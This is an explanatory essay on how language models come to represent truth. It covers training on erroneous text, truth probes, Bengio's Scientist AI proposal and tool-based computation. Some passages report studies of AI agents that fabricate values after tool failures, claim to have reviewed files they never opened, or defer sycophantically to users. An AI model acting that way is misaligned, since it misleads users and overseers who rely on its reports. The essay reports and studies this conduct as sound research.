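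The result at $L = 1$ contradicts the claim that consistent errors always survive. The error adds the same offset every time, so it is completely consistent, yet models of every size assign the correct solution more than half the probability. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

A third experiment, using models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, kept the list of possible errors fixed and varied the rule for choosing among them. When the choice was random, the 474-million-parameter model's share was 54.9%. The share fell to 43.4% when the error depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a rule the model could learn. It was about 49% when the error depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn. The gap was similar at 3.08 billion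 parameters, with 56.6% for random errors and 43.7% for learnable ones.

So the models seem to filter out an error to the extent that they can't predict it from the problem. If that carries over to larger models, they would probably struggle to filter out popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because these are very predictable.

But a share below 50% doesn't prove that the model has switched to the false rule. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular error in the text, with 65.1% of their combined probability. Greater uncertainty in the model's arithmetic would also lower the share, and Krestnikov couldn't distinguish the two explanations, partly because the two texts contained different problems.

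All these models are small, and nearly all the evidence comes from artificial mathematics. The type of network may matter too, since an older design with 413 million parameters showed hardly any lean towards the true answer (51.2%). Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models. The experiments also gave right and wrong solutions the same format and style, which keeps the comparison clean but removes clues that a model trained on the web could use.

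### Why a model might keep track of truth

One such clue is that a page with one false statement probably has others. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the earth is flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis and show how this pattern could lead a model to represent truth without anyone training it to.

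They looked for the pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were certainly false. If these had been spread at random, two events from the same article would both be marked false in 0.044% of cases, but they were in 0.09%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in annotation of this kind an event is "certainly false" if the article presents it as not having happened, as in "the company did not sign the contract". An article full of such sentences can be entirely accurate. The hypothesis is still plausible, given how conspiracy websites read.

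Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which the hypothesis holds exactly. Each text makes two statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Japan is Tokyo." Both are true with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both answers are random. Let $T$ be a hidden variable that is 1 for a true text and 0 for a random one. A model that has learned the facts can infer $T$ from whether the first statement is true, which helps it predict the second.

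We can calculate how much it helps. If there are $A$ possible answers and the model knows $T$, the second answer costs it nothing in a true text and $\log_2 A$ bits in a random one. If the model ignores $T$, it has to hedge. For large $A$, hedging costs an extra $-\log_2 \rho$ bits in true texts and $-\log_2(1-\rho)$ in random ones, which on average comes to

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

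Keeping track of $T$ saves one bit per text at $\rho = 0.5$ and only about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$, but the smaller saving was enough for a one-layer network to learn to do it. Trained at $\rho = 0.99$, the network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. At that stage it gave the correct second answer a probability near 1 even if the first statement was false. After about 7,500 batches, its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text) began to differ in a simple way between true and false texts. At roughly the same time, it stopped giving the correct second answer a high probability after a false first statement.

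To do this, the network retrieves the answer it has memorised for the first subject and, in effect, subtracts the answer in the text. If the two answers match, they largely cancel, and the resulting vector is short. The next step rescales all vectors to the same length. This magnifies whatever is left in the short vectors, including the prediction for the second answer, so the network becomes more confident after a true statement.

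Something similar seems to happen in a real model, though not necessarily by the same mechanism. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual one, Llama-3-8B gave the correct ending about 4.5 times less probability than after true sentences.

Shanahan argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein's (2024) comparison of such a model to people, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, is a good answer. People are partly products of natural selection, which favours having descendants, but they track the truth in some domains because doing so is a means to that end.

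This answer has two large qualifications. First, in the artificial language, "true" means only the most common answer in the training text for that subject. If nearly every text gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, a text with "Canberra" would count as false. Second, the network uses the variable only to predict text. After a false statement, it lowers the probability of the correct answer, because a good imitation of an unreliable writer should make the next sentence unreliable too.

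### What probes find inside models

Researchers look for a representation of truth in a trained model by using a probe, a small classifier. They feed the model statements labelled true or false, record its activations, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define a direction in activation space. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a "truth direction" learned on one topic also distinguished true statements from false ones on other topics.

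Wording alone does not explain why probes of two Llama-2 models scored so well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of statements about cities and tested it on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. It scored 0.50, which is chance, whereas the probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

The most systematic test of how far the direction generalises is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026). They used five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of behaviour that is right or wrong. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. It failed when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. There its AUROC was about 0.55. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true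 statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Training on all the kinds of statement together, including these sycophantic answers, produced one direction that worked for all of them. But the model may not use that direction much. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along it, the model became slightly worse at favouring correct answers over incorrect ones. Pushing them along most of the directions specific to one kind of statement made it slightly better.

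Probes also do badly on claims that have to be worked out. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that probes could tell almost perfectly whether a city was in the stated country, but did much worse on statements about how many of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, and one trained on lists of five scored only 0.82. In arithmetic, probes handled single operations such as 37 + 15 = 52, but one trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The largest model had 9 billion parameters and gave no written reasoning, so a stronger model might do better. Still, the truth direction was weakest for the kind of claim that people are least likely to have written down.

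Even a probe with a perfect score may be tracking something that only coincides with truth in the test. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of an earlier probe whose training data contained no negations. When they added some, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Poulis and colleagues found a similar failure in the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe trained there on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards, as if it detected only that Paris and France go together. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

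Other coincidences are harder to remove because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. On such statements, researchers can't distinguish "true" from "true and easy to verify online" or "true and believed by most Westerners". Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation should count as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, logically coherent, the same across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that the problem can persist even when the competing property is known. When a probe was trained only on cases in which the true answer was also the prescribed one, researchers could not tell which of the two it had learned, and more tests on such cases would never have revealed it. After they added labelled cases in which the two differed, a new probe recovered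 the truth perfectly in the main test.

Typicality is the most important rival explanation here, and there is direct evidence that it plays a part. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements with typos, in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or in French and Spanish. The less probable the model found the new wording, the worse the probes separated true statements from false ones, even though the researchers had trained new probes on the rewritten statements. This happened in all four model families they tested, and also for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Rewording the statements didn't change whether they were true, so what the probes detect must depend partly on how closely a sentence resembles the training text.

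Many probes also have no way to show that a model lacks information about a statement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) gave 16 models statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Common probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false. A probe with a third category for "neither" did much better, and its directions for true and false were not exact opposites.

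One experiment suggests that probes track something steadier than what a model is saying at the moment. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They tested it on falsehoods that the figure would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through a luminiferous aether. The probe scores were scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Training the model on in-character answers raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05, and when challenged, the model stood by them just 14% of the time. By contrast, a kind of training that makes a model broadly malicious raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

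So a model can role-play as Darwin while its activations still represent the aether as false. But nearly all modern writing about the aether also treats it as false, so the experiment can't show whether the activations track the truth or what modern writers say. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may be tracking coherence or likelihood.

It is also possible to look for truth in the probabilities themselves. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) compute how probable a claim is after a prompt that introduces a factual statement and after one that introduces a non-factual statement:

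$$\hat E(y) = \log q(y \mid \text{factual}) - \log q(y \mid \text{non-factual})$$

A rare name or an awkward phrase lowers both terms, so subtracting one from the other should cancel much of its effect. In English, the difference separates true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.78. The probability of the claim alone gets 0.73, so the subtraction adds only 0.05. In Hindi and Thai, the difference gets only about 0.6.

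### What text alone can and cannot filter out

Training on text alone is enough to filter out many scattered errors, mainly because no single one of them is common, and perhaps also because networks slightly favour answers they can predict.

It may also be enough for some popular misconceptions. The pages that contradict the arthritis myth are probably also more accurate about drug doses and anatomy. A model that has learned which pages are reliable could use this information to identify the correct answer, even if those pages are in the minority. But training to predict text does not favour that answer when a base model is imitating someone who believes the myth. Proposals such as Scientist AI would train a model to use this information to estimate what is true.

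The clues described above don't help if the reliable writers all make the same mistake. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and careful textbooks repeated the number for the next three decades. If a model had been trained on everything written up to 1955, the best sources in its training data would have given 48, alongside thousands of correct statements about biology. The error was also consistent and easy to predict, so every clue would have counted in its favour. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected it in 1956 by spreading the chromosomes out under a microscope and counting 46.

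## Training a model to separate "someone wrote it" from "it is true"

Scientist AI is a proposal to train a model to estimate the probability that a statement is true, rather than to predict the next token. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, proposed it mainly for safety, because they worry that a model trained to imitate people will also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. But the method also bears on whether a model has to inherit people's mistakes.

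### From the next token to the truth of a statement

The plan is to rewrite roughly the same text that current models learn from. One example in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The rewritten version records that the society's FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true even if the claim itself is false. Text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", can be rewritten the same way, as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which is either true or false.

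They call such a record a communication act, and it includes the source, venue and date. They reserve a second form, factual syntax, for measured values, proven statements and the outputs of programs that someone has run. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) counted claims in scientific papers, as well as tweets, as communication acts.

On its own, this rewriting would produce a model that predicts who says what. The next step therefore adds a hidden variable, which the data don't show and the model has to infer. For each record of a source asserting X, the candidate explanations must include "X is true". A component called the Explainer proposes others, for example that the source belongs to a group with a shared false belief. The main network, the Predictor, gives each explanation a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities so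 that together they explain the records better. The Predictor therefore has to estimate the probability that X is true even in subjects where the data contain only people's claims.

The last step is the training target. Let $D_n$ be the $n$ records and $P_0$ the prior, which is the set of probabilities before any records come in. The Predictor's answer $Q(y \mid x)$, its probability for a statement $y$ given a context $x$, should approach the Bayesian posterior:

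$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

The prior covers possible causal accounts of the world, written as programs, and favours short ones. The records then shift probability towards the accounts that make those records likely. This resembles the argument from compression, which left a gap because a model can learn the true rules of multiplication and still give wrong answers as often as people do. Scientist AI is meant to close that gap by letting a user ask about the hidden variable directly. The user can ask how probable it is that a certain person will say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and can separately ask how probable it is that it does. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the Predictor to a "queryable" network of theories.

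### Ten sources that repeat a claim

Suppose that a claim has a probability of 1% before anyone looks at the sources, and that a source asserts it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. (All these numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule says how the records $D$ change the odds:

$$\frac{P(X \mid D)}{P(\text{not } X \mid D)} = \frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)} \times \frac{P(D \mid X)}{P(D \mid \text{not } X)}$$

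The odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 99. One assertion doubles them, because a source is twice as likely to assert the claim if it is true (0.6) as if it is false (0.3). Ten independent assertions multiply the odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which makes the claim 91% probable. If nine of the sources copied the first, they would have agreed with it whether or not it was right, so only the first assertion counts and the probability is 2%.

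Usually nobody knows whether the sources copied, so copying becomes another hidden variable. Say there is a 1% chance that nine of them copied the first and a 99% chance that all ten are independent. The probability that all ten assert the claim is then

$$0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times 0.6^{10} \approx 0.0120 \quad \text{if it is true}$$

$$0.01 \times 0.3 + 0.99 \times 0.3^{10} \approx 0.0030 \quad \text{if it is false}$$

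A slight suspicion of copying lowers the ratio from 1,024 to about 4, which leaves the claim only 3.9% probable. Ten independent sources would all assert a given false claim about six times in a million, but with copying they would all assert it 30% of the time.

A base model gives ten copies the same weight as ten independent reports because it is trained to predict how often people write the sentence. A model that approximated the posterior would do much better, provided it could infer who copied whom. The dates in the records would help, and so would shared mistakes, which editors of old manuscripts use to work out that one scribe copied another. Copying is harder to detect when a web page rewords a claim without naming its source.

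### What the paper proves

Bengio and colleagues' accuracy results concern how close the Predictor gets to the posterior, and they don't prove that its answers are true, because the posterior can itself be wrong if the data or the prior are poor. The results require a training objective that is zero when the Predictor equals the posterior and positive otherwise. They also assume that training works, meaning that the share of users' questions on which the Predictor misses the posterior by more than a given margin shrinks to zero, however small the margin.

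It follows that unwarranted confidence becomes rare. Suppose we count it as a failure when the Predictor gives a statement more than 95% probability and the posterior gives it less than 90%. Every such failure is a gap of more than five percentage points, and we assumed that gaps of that size become rare. The proof is correct, but it takes only a few lines because the assumption is already close to the conclusion.

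Another result covers observable statements whose truth or falsehood follows from the observed data. With enough data and computation, a Predictor sorts these statements into "true", "false" and "unknown" nearly as the posterior would with unlimited data. This result also assumes that some causal account covered by the prior is correct and that the growing data reveal enough about the world's causal structure.

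The data neither imply nor rule out most statements that people want to ask about. For these, Bengio and colleagues give an informal argument about intervals. Even if it is uncertain whether an action will cause harm, the question of whether the posterior probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95 has a definite mathematical answer. If the Predictor is never off by more than 0.01, an output between 0.91 and 0.94 means that the posterior probability is between 0.90 and 0.95.

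The paper describes the computation required only as "enough". It gives no rate and leaves for future work how far a real Predictor would fall short. Computing the posterior exactly is generally infeasible, so even a very large training run could miss it by 30 points on many questions without contradicting the results.

The paper's main theorem is about safety. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would let a specified harm through by underestimating the risk:

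$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because the harms they consider would require coordinated errors on many questions and training doesn't reward such coordination. They concede that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, so even with a tiny bound, a user wouldn't know how often the answers are right.

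### Whether the posterior gets beyond human writing

Unlike frequency matching, a posterior can contradict what most people say, but it still depends on the same records. If two possible worlds were equally likely to produce those records, the records leave the prior odds between them unchanged.

In the earlier example, a model was trained on everything written up to 1955, when textbooks gave human cells 48 chromosomes. A good Predictor would infer that most textbooks had copied the number, so it would be less sure of 48 than a base model would be. It might give 46 a fair chance, because Painter had hesitated between 46 and 48 in 1921. But it couldn't have settled the question without something like Tjio and Levan's new count. So where there is only testimony, the proposal makes a model better at weighing human writing, but the model still depends on that writing.

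In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that current models would say the Earth is flat if their training data repeated it often enough. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that they mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, at least when a model isn't playing someone who believes one, and pointed instead to biases that most people share. These are a hard test for Scientist AI too, since sources that are reliable on other subjects may contain them. Bengio answers that an explanation has to fit the rest of the data. This should help if people are prejudiced about a group's exam performance and the data include the exam results, but not if the other records contain the same bias.

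The hidden variable "X is true" might also lose its meaning. For most claims, there is no record of whether X is true, so the variable might come to stand for something like "respectable sources say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain what many people say in many languages, along with the relevant measurements. A variable with the wrong meaning would fit some of this evidence badly and make the whole account longer. They present this as a premise to be tested. When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning and said he couldn't completely rule it out.

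The reply is fairly convincing for subjects like medicine, where measurements often contradict respectable opinion and the two meanings would lead to different predictions. It is weaker where the records contain only opinion.

### What anchors the verified facts

The verified facts would include theorems with proofs in Lean, scientific observations and, most importantly according to Bengio, the outputs of computer programs. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the method needs some verified facts, but that their subject hardly matters. The Predictor mainly uses them to learn the difference between "someone wrote it" and "it is true", so that users can later ask about psychology or politics in the second form, even though a checked theorem provides no evidence about those subjects.

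Someone also has to decide what counts as verified. The definition that Bengio and colleagues use allows only a single measurement, a program's output or a proven theorem. Yet they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and that is a well-established conclusion that people drew from many observations.

Bengio expects a small percentage of errors among the verified facts to make little difference. That seems plausible for scattered errors, but one wrong entry could do a lot of damage in its own subject. If the designers had entered "human cells have 48 chromosomes" as a verified fact in 1955, its posterior probability would have been 1, and no later evidence could have lowered it. It would be safer to record only that Painter reported counting 48. Bengio suggests something similar in the interview: a separate form for observations, which can be noisy or even fraudulent.

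Some statements never get checked. Historians still argue about whether Richard III had his nephews killed in the Tower of London, and the records consist of what people wrote about it. Training would improve the Predictor's probability for this claim only to the extent that a more accurate probability helps explain what the chroniclers wrote, so the prior can make a large difference. In the example with nine copying sources, a prior of 1% gives a posterior of 2%, and a prior of 10% gives a posterior of 18%. Each posterior is correct for its prior, and the paper's results show only that the Predictor will approach whichever one it was trained towards. On contested moral claims, Bengio and colleagues say they can't guarantee convergence to the moral truth.

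Wiblin asked whether what the network learns from mathematics and the hard sciences might not hold in a field like psychology. Bengio replied that the network would fail by being unsure, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. The ideal posterior would behave like that, but a trained network might not. The common probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested often classified statements about nonexistent cities as true or false with high confidence.

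### Experiments so far

Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* (10 November 2026) still describes Scientist AI as something researchers are building. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating Scientist AI's core components. The theory paper lists the requirements for rewriting the text but doesn't give an algorithm for doing it.

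Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. One is to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other is to take an existing model and continue its training with the new objective and the rewritten text. The second approach is much cheaper and would give a more capable model, but it loses the mathematical guarantees.

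Experiments on ordinary language models give mixed evidence about whether networks learn from labels on their training text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on statements linking famous people to random aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with a set of questions and answers in the training text, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, without any related questions and answers. The model made more use of the new statements that carried the reliable tag.

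So a network trained only to predict text can learn to absorb more from a reliable source. But the difference was small, and in the first round the model also absorbed some of the false statements, which made its answers slightly worse.

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on invented documents, including some in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document came with strongly worded warnings, before and after the text, that none of it had happened. Across all the tests, the trained models identified such claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. On the Sheeran documents, the model resisted the claim in 22% of its answers, with or without the warnings. Models readily follow such warnings in a prompt, so the problem arises when models are trained on them.

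Penman raised the figure to about 91%, without any warnings in the text, by adding a module that alters the updates to the network's parameters during training. But the module had learned from a model that was told which claims were fictional, and it treats whatever passes through it as fictional without determining whether it is true.

The proposal could still work, because Scientist AI would also have to give each claim a probability of being true, whereas Penman's warnings were just more text for the network to predict. But labeling a false claim isn't enough to stop a network from learning it. If LawZero continues training an existing model, most of the improvement will have to come from the new objective.

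## Which claims a computation can settle

A language model can answer a question using computation outside its own network. If someone asks whether 2,147,483,649 is prime, most current models can write a short program, have a computer run it, and base the reply on the output. Running such a program is a computed check because the output doesn't depend on what people have written.

### Checking whether a number is prime

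The simplest program tries to divide the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on. It can stop at the square root, because if $n = a \times b$, the smaller factor is at most $\sqrt n$. The square root of 2,147,483,647 is about 46,340.95, so the program tries every number up to 46,340. None of them divides it, so it is prime. With 2,147,483,649, the program stops at the second division, because

$$2{,}147{,}483{,}649 = 3 \times 715{,}827{,}883$$

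Euler had to do his divisions by hand, so he first proved that any prime factor of 2,147,483,647 leaves a remainder of 1 or 63 when divided by 248. This cut the number of candidates from 46,339 to fewer than 400. A program that used the same shortcut would be faster, but its answer would depend on Euler's argument as well as the divisions.

### Where errors can enter

The model translates the question into code, a computer runs the code, and the model reports the result. Each step can go wrong.

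Suppose someone asks whether $2^{31}-1$ is prime, and the model copies the expression into Python code as `2^31-1`. In Python, `^` compares two numbers bit by bit instead of raising one to the power of the other, so the expression comes to 28. The program correctly finds that 28 isn't prime and gives no error message, and the model wrongly replies that $2^{31}-1$ isn't prime.

A program designed to compute the right thing can also contain a bug. Java's usual format for whole numbers holds nothing above 2,147,483,647, and larger results wrap around to negative numbers. A textbook loop for trial division continues as long as $d \times d$ is at most $n$. If $n$ is 2,147,483,647, this is always true, because the format has no larger number. The loop runs past the square root until $d$ reaches $n$, which divides itself, and the program wrongly returns "not prime". If a programmer forces 2,147,483,649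 into the same format, it becomes −2,147,483,647. The loop then never starts, and the program wrongly returns "prime" unless the programmer has excluded negative numbers.

A current model would be unlikely to make either mistake, but harder tasks leave more room for them. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models estimate the effect of a treatment or policy by writing a program in the statistics language R. The researchers generated the datasets themselves and compared each estimate with one from their own fixed program. Of 426 analyses that ran without an error message, 66 (15.5%) failed, 40 because the estimate differed from the reference by more than 50% and 26 because they gave no usable estimate. With a tolerance of 10%, 27.2% failed. When Claude Sonnet's code ran, its estimate passed 98% of the time, compared with 22% for Kimi.

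Another of their experiments shows roughly how much of the trouble comes from translation. Models read about a study, chose a statistical design, and wrote code for it. They got both the estimate and its standard error right 15.0% of the time. When the researchers substituted the reference design and its conventions, the figure rose to 51.5%. So choosing the wrong design caused many of the failures, but nearly half the attempts failed even with the right one.

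In an early trial, models from two companies produced the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, so agreement between models doesn't guarantee that their programs are right. Systems that turn questions into database queries also produce what *LYNX* (2026) calls "executable-but-incorrect programs".

A model can report a wrong answer even when its program computed the right one. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When to Trust Tools?* A model had to find the smallest distance $a$ from the origin to the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$ and give $a^2$. With $u = x^2$, the squared distance is $u^2/4 - 8u + 81$, which has a minimum of 17 at $u = 16$. The model's program output 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its written reasoning. In every pairing of four open models with four sets of mathematics problems, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring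 a correct output in this way.

A model may also report a result that no program produced. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and had the tool return nothing usable. In 14.1% of its replies, the model stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for not answering. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. Adding one sentence that told the model to say first whether the retrieval had worked reduced the overall rate to 0.87%.

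Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, but newer ones still misreport what they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs with misleading reports as in the runs where they opened every file. For software, *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives the rule that a model shouldn't report that the tests pass when the test runner crashed.

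Using a tool still has clear benefits. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) had models predict the output of code, and a tool fixed 58% of their calculation errors. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) measured a gap between the intermediate results models wrote down and their final answers. The gap nearly disappeared when a tool did the last calculation. In such cases, we also have a better idea of why the model gives its answer.

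Some answers are easy to check without trusting any of the three steps. Anyone who multiplies 3 by 715,827,883 on paper can confirm that 2,147,483,649 isn't prime, no matter how the model found the factors. Confirming that a number is prime is harder, but Vaughan Pratt proved in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate, a list of numbers that a simple program can use to confirm quickly that the number is prime.

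### Wolfram's case for adding computation

Stephen Wolfram, who created the Wolfram Language and the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha, is the best-known advocate of this combination. He made the case in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT* (Wolfram, 2023). ChatGPT had given plausible but wrong answers for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, for $3^{73}$ and for the circumference of an ellipse. Wolfram explained that a network can generalise from many examples of distances between cities, but that this isn't enough when the answer needs an algorithm. Wolfram|Alpha computes the distance from the cities' stored coordinates.

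Wolfram thought ChatGPT could send queries to Wolfram|Alpha in ordinary English, and Wolfram|Alpha would turn them into exact code. This moves the translation to another program but doesn't remove it. Wolfram also acknowledged that people care about many things that have no formal representation, and that on those ChatGPT is "on its own".

In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*, Wolfram (2026) describes a product based on the same division of labour. Wolfram argues that language models are broad and in many ways human-like but not precise, so they need a "foundation tool" that supplies precise knowledge and deep computation. The method, computation-augmented generation, inserts freshly computed results into the text as the model generates it, whereas the older method of retrieval inserts passages from existing documents.

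Wolfram sells this tool, and the failures of 2023 are a poor guide to current models, which can write and run their own Python code. The contrast between breadth and precision also fits less well now that AI systems have found proofs of famous open problems, with every step exact enough for a computer to check. But there is still a good reason to hand over a long calculation. Suppose a model did all 46,339 divisions in writing and made a slip, at random, in one out of every 10,000. The chance of getting through without a slip would be

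$$0.9999^{46{,}339} \approx 0.0097$$

or about 1%. A program applies the same rule at every step, and hardware faults are rare enough to ignore here.

Much precise knowledge comes from people rather than from computation. For example, no algorithm can work out from first principles how many turkeys there are in Turkey, which is one of Wolfram's favourite test questions. According to Wolfram's product page, experts collected and curated the data over decades, rather than scraping it from websites. Careful selection probably makes the figures much more reliable than an average web page, but someone still had to count or estimate the turkeys and report the number.

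Computation alone doesn't settle even the Chicago example. A reader pointed out in the comments that Wolfram's essay gives two distances, 6,296 miles and 6,313 miles. Both may be correct, since the distance depends on which points represent the two cities and which model of the Earth's shape the program uses.

### What a program can always decide

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some program, given any question in the class, always stops with the right answer. "Is $n$ prime?" is decidable because trial division works for every $n$. The definition is about classes because any single question is trivially decidable. Either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if we don't know which.

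In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the class of statements about whole numbers that use only addition, equality and logical words is decidable. One such statement is "Every number is either twice some number or one more than twice some number", with "twice $x$" written as $x + x$. The class is no longer decidable if the statements may also use multiplication.

A decidable question can still take too long to answer. For a prime with 100 digits, trial division could need around $10^{50}$ divisions, which would take a computer doing a billion billion divisions a second more than $10^{24}$ years. Better methods prove such a number prime in seconds or less. For very large numbers, programmers often use the Miller–Rabin test, which does a calculation with a randomly chosen number. A prime always passes, and a composite number passes with probability at most 1/4. The chance that a composite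 number passes 50 independent rounds is therefore at most $4^{-50}$, which is below $10^{-30}$. Passing all 50 is an excellent reason to believe that the number is prime, though it isn't a proof.

### Searches that can only refute a claim

Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. A program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, the program will eventually find a counterexample and stop. If it is true, the program will run forever, and we can never learn from the search alone that it will not stop.

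*Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps* reports a search up to $4 \times 10^{18}$ that found no exception to the conjecture. After an earlier search reached $4 \times 10^{14}$, the mathematician Herman te Riele told Science News that such computations prove the conjecture only "for a finite set of even numbers" (*Prime conjecture verified to new heights*).

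Mathematicians have a better reason to believe it, which De Econometrist (2026), a Dutch student magazine, also mentions. Near a large number $N$, about one number in $\ln N$ is prime. If primes were scattered at random with that density, an even number $N$ would be the sum of two primes in roughly

$$\frac{N}{2(\ln N)^2}$$

ways. At $4 \times 10^{18}$ this comes to about a quadrillion, and it keeps growing, so an exception beyond that point would be an enormous coincidence. But primes aren't random, so this is an argument for expecting the conjecture to be true and not a proof.

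Long runs of successful checks have misled people. According to the Mertens conjecture, a certain running total over the whole numbers up to $x$ always stays between $-\sqrt x$ and $\sqrt x$. The conjecture had passed every numerical test when te Riele and Andrew Odlyzko disproved it in 1985, and they did not find a specific $x$ at which it fails.

Language models also use programs for this kind of testing. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that worked out the value $\sqrt 3$ from a simple case and then ran a program to try it in others. Such testing can show that a guess is wrong, but it can't prove the guess is right if the problem has infinitely many cases.

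A proof can cover all the cases at once. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that encodes how the primes are distributed, and a program could have refuted it by finding a zero in the wrong place. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to a statement about ordinary whole numbers, namely that for every $n \ge 1$

$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n$$

Here $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the divisors of $n$, and $H_n$ is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. For $n = 12$, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. However many values of $n$ a computer checks, infinitely many remain. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with AI, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

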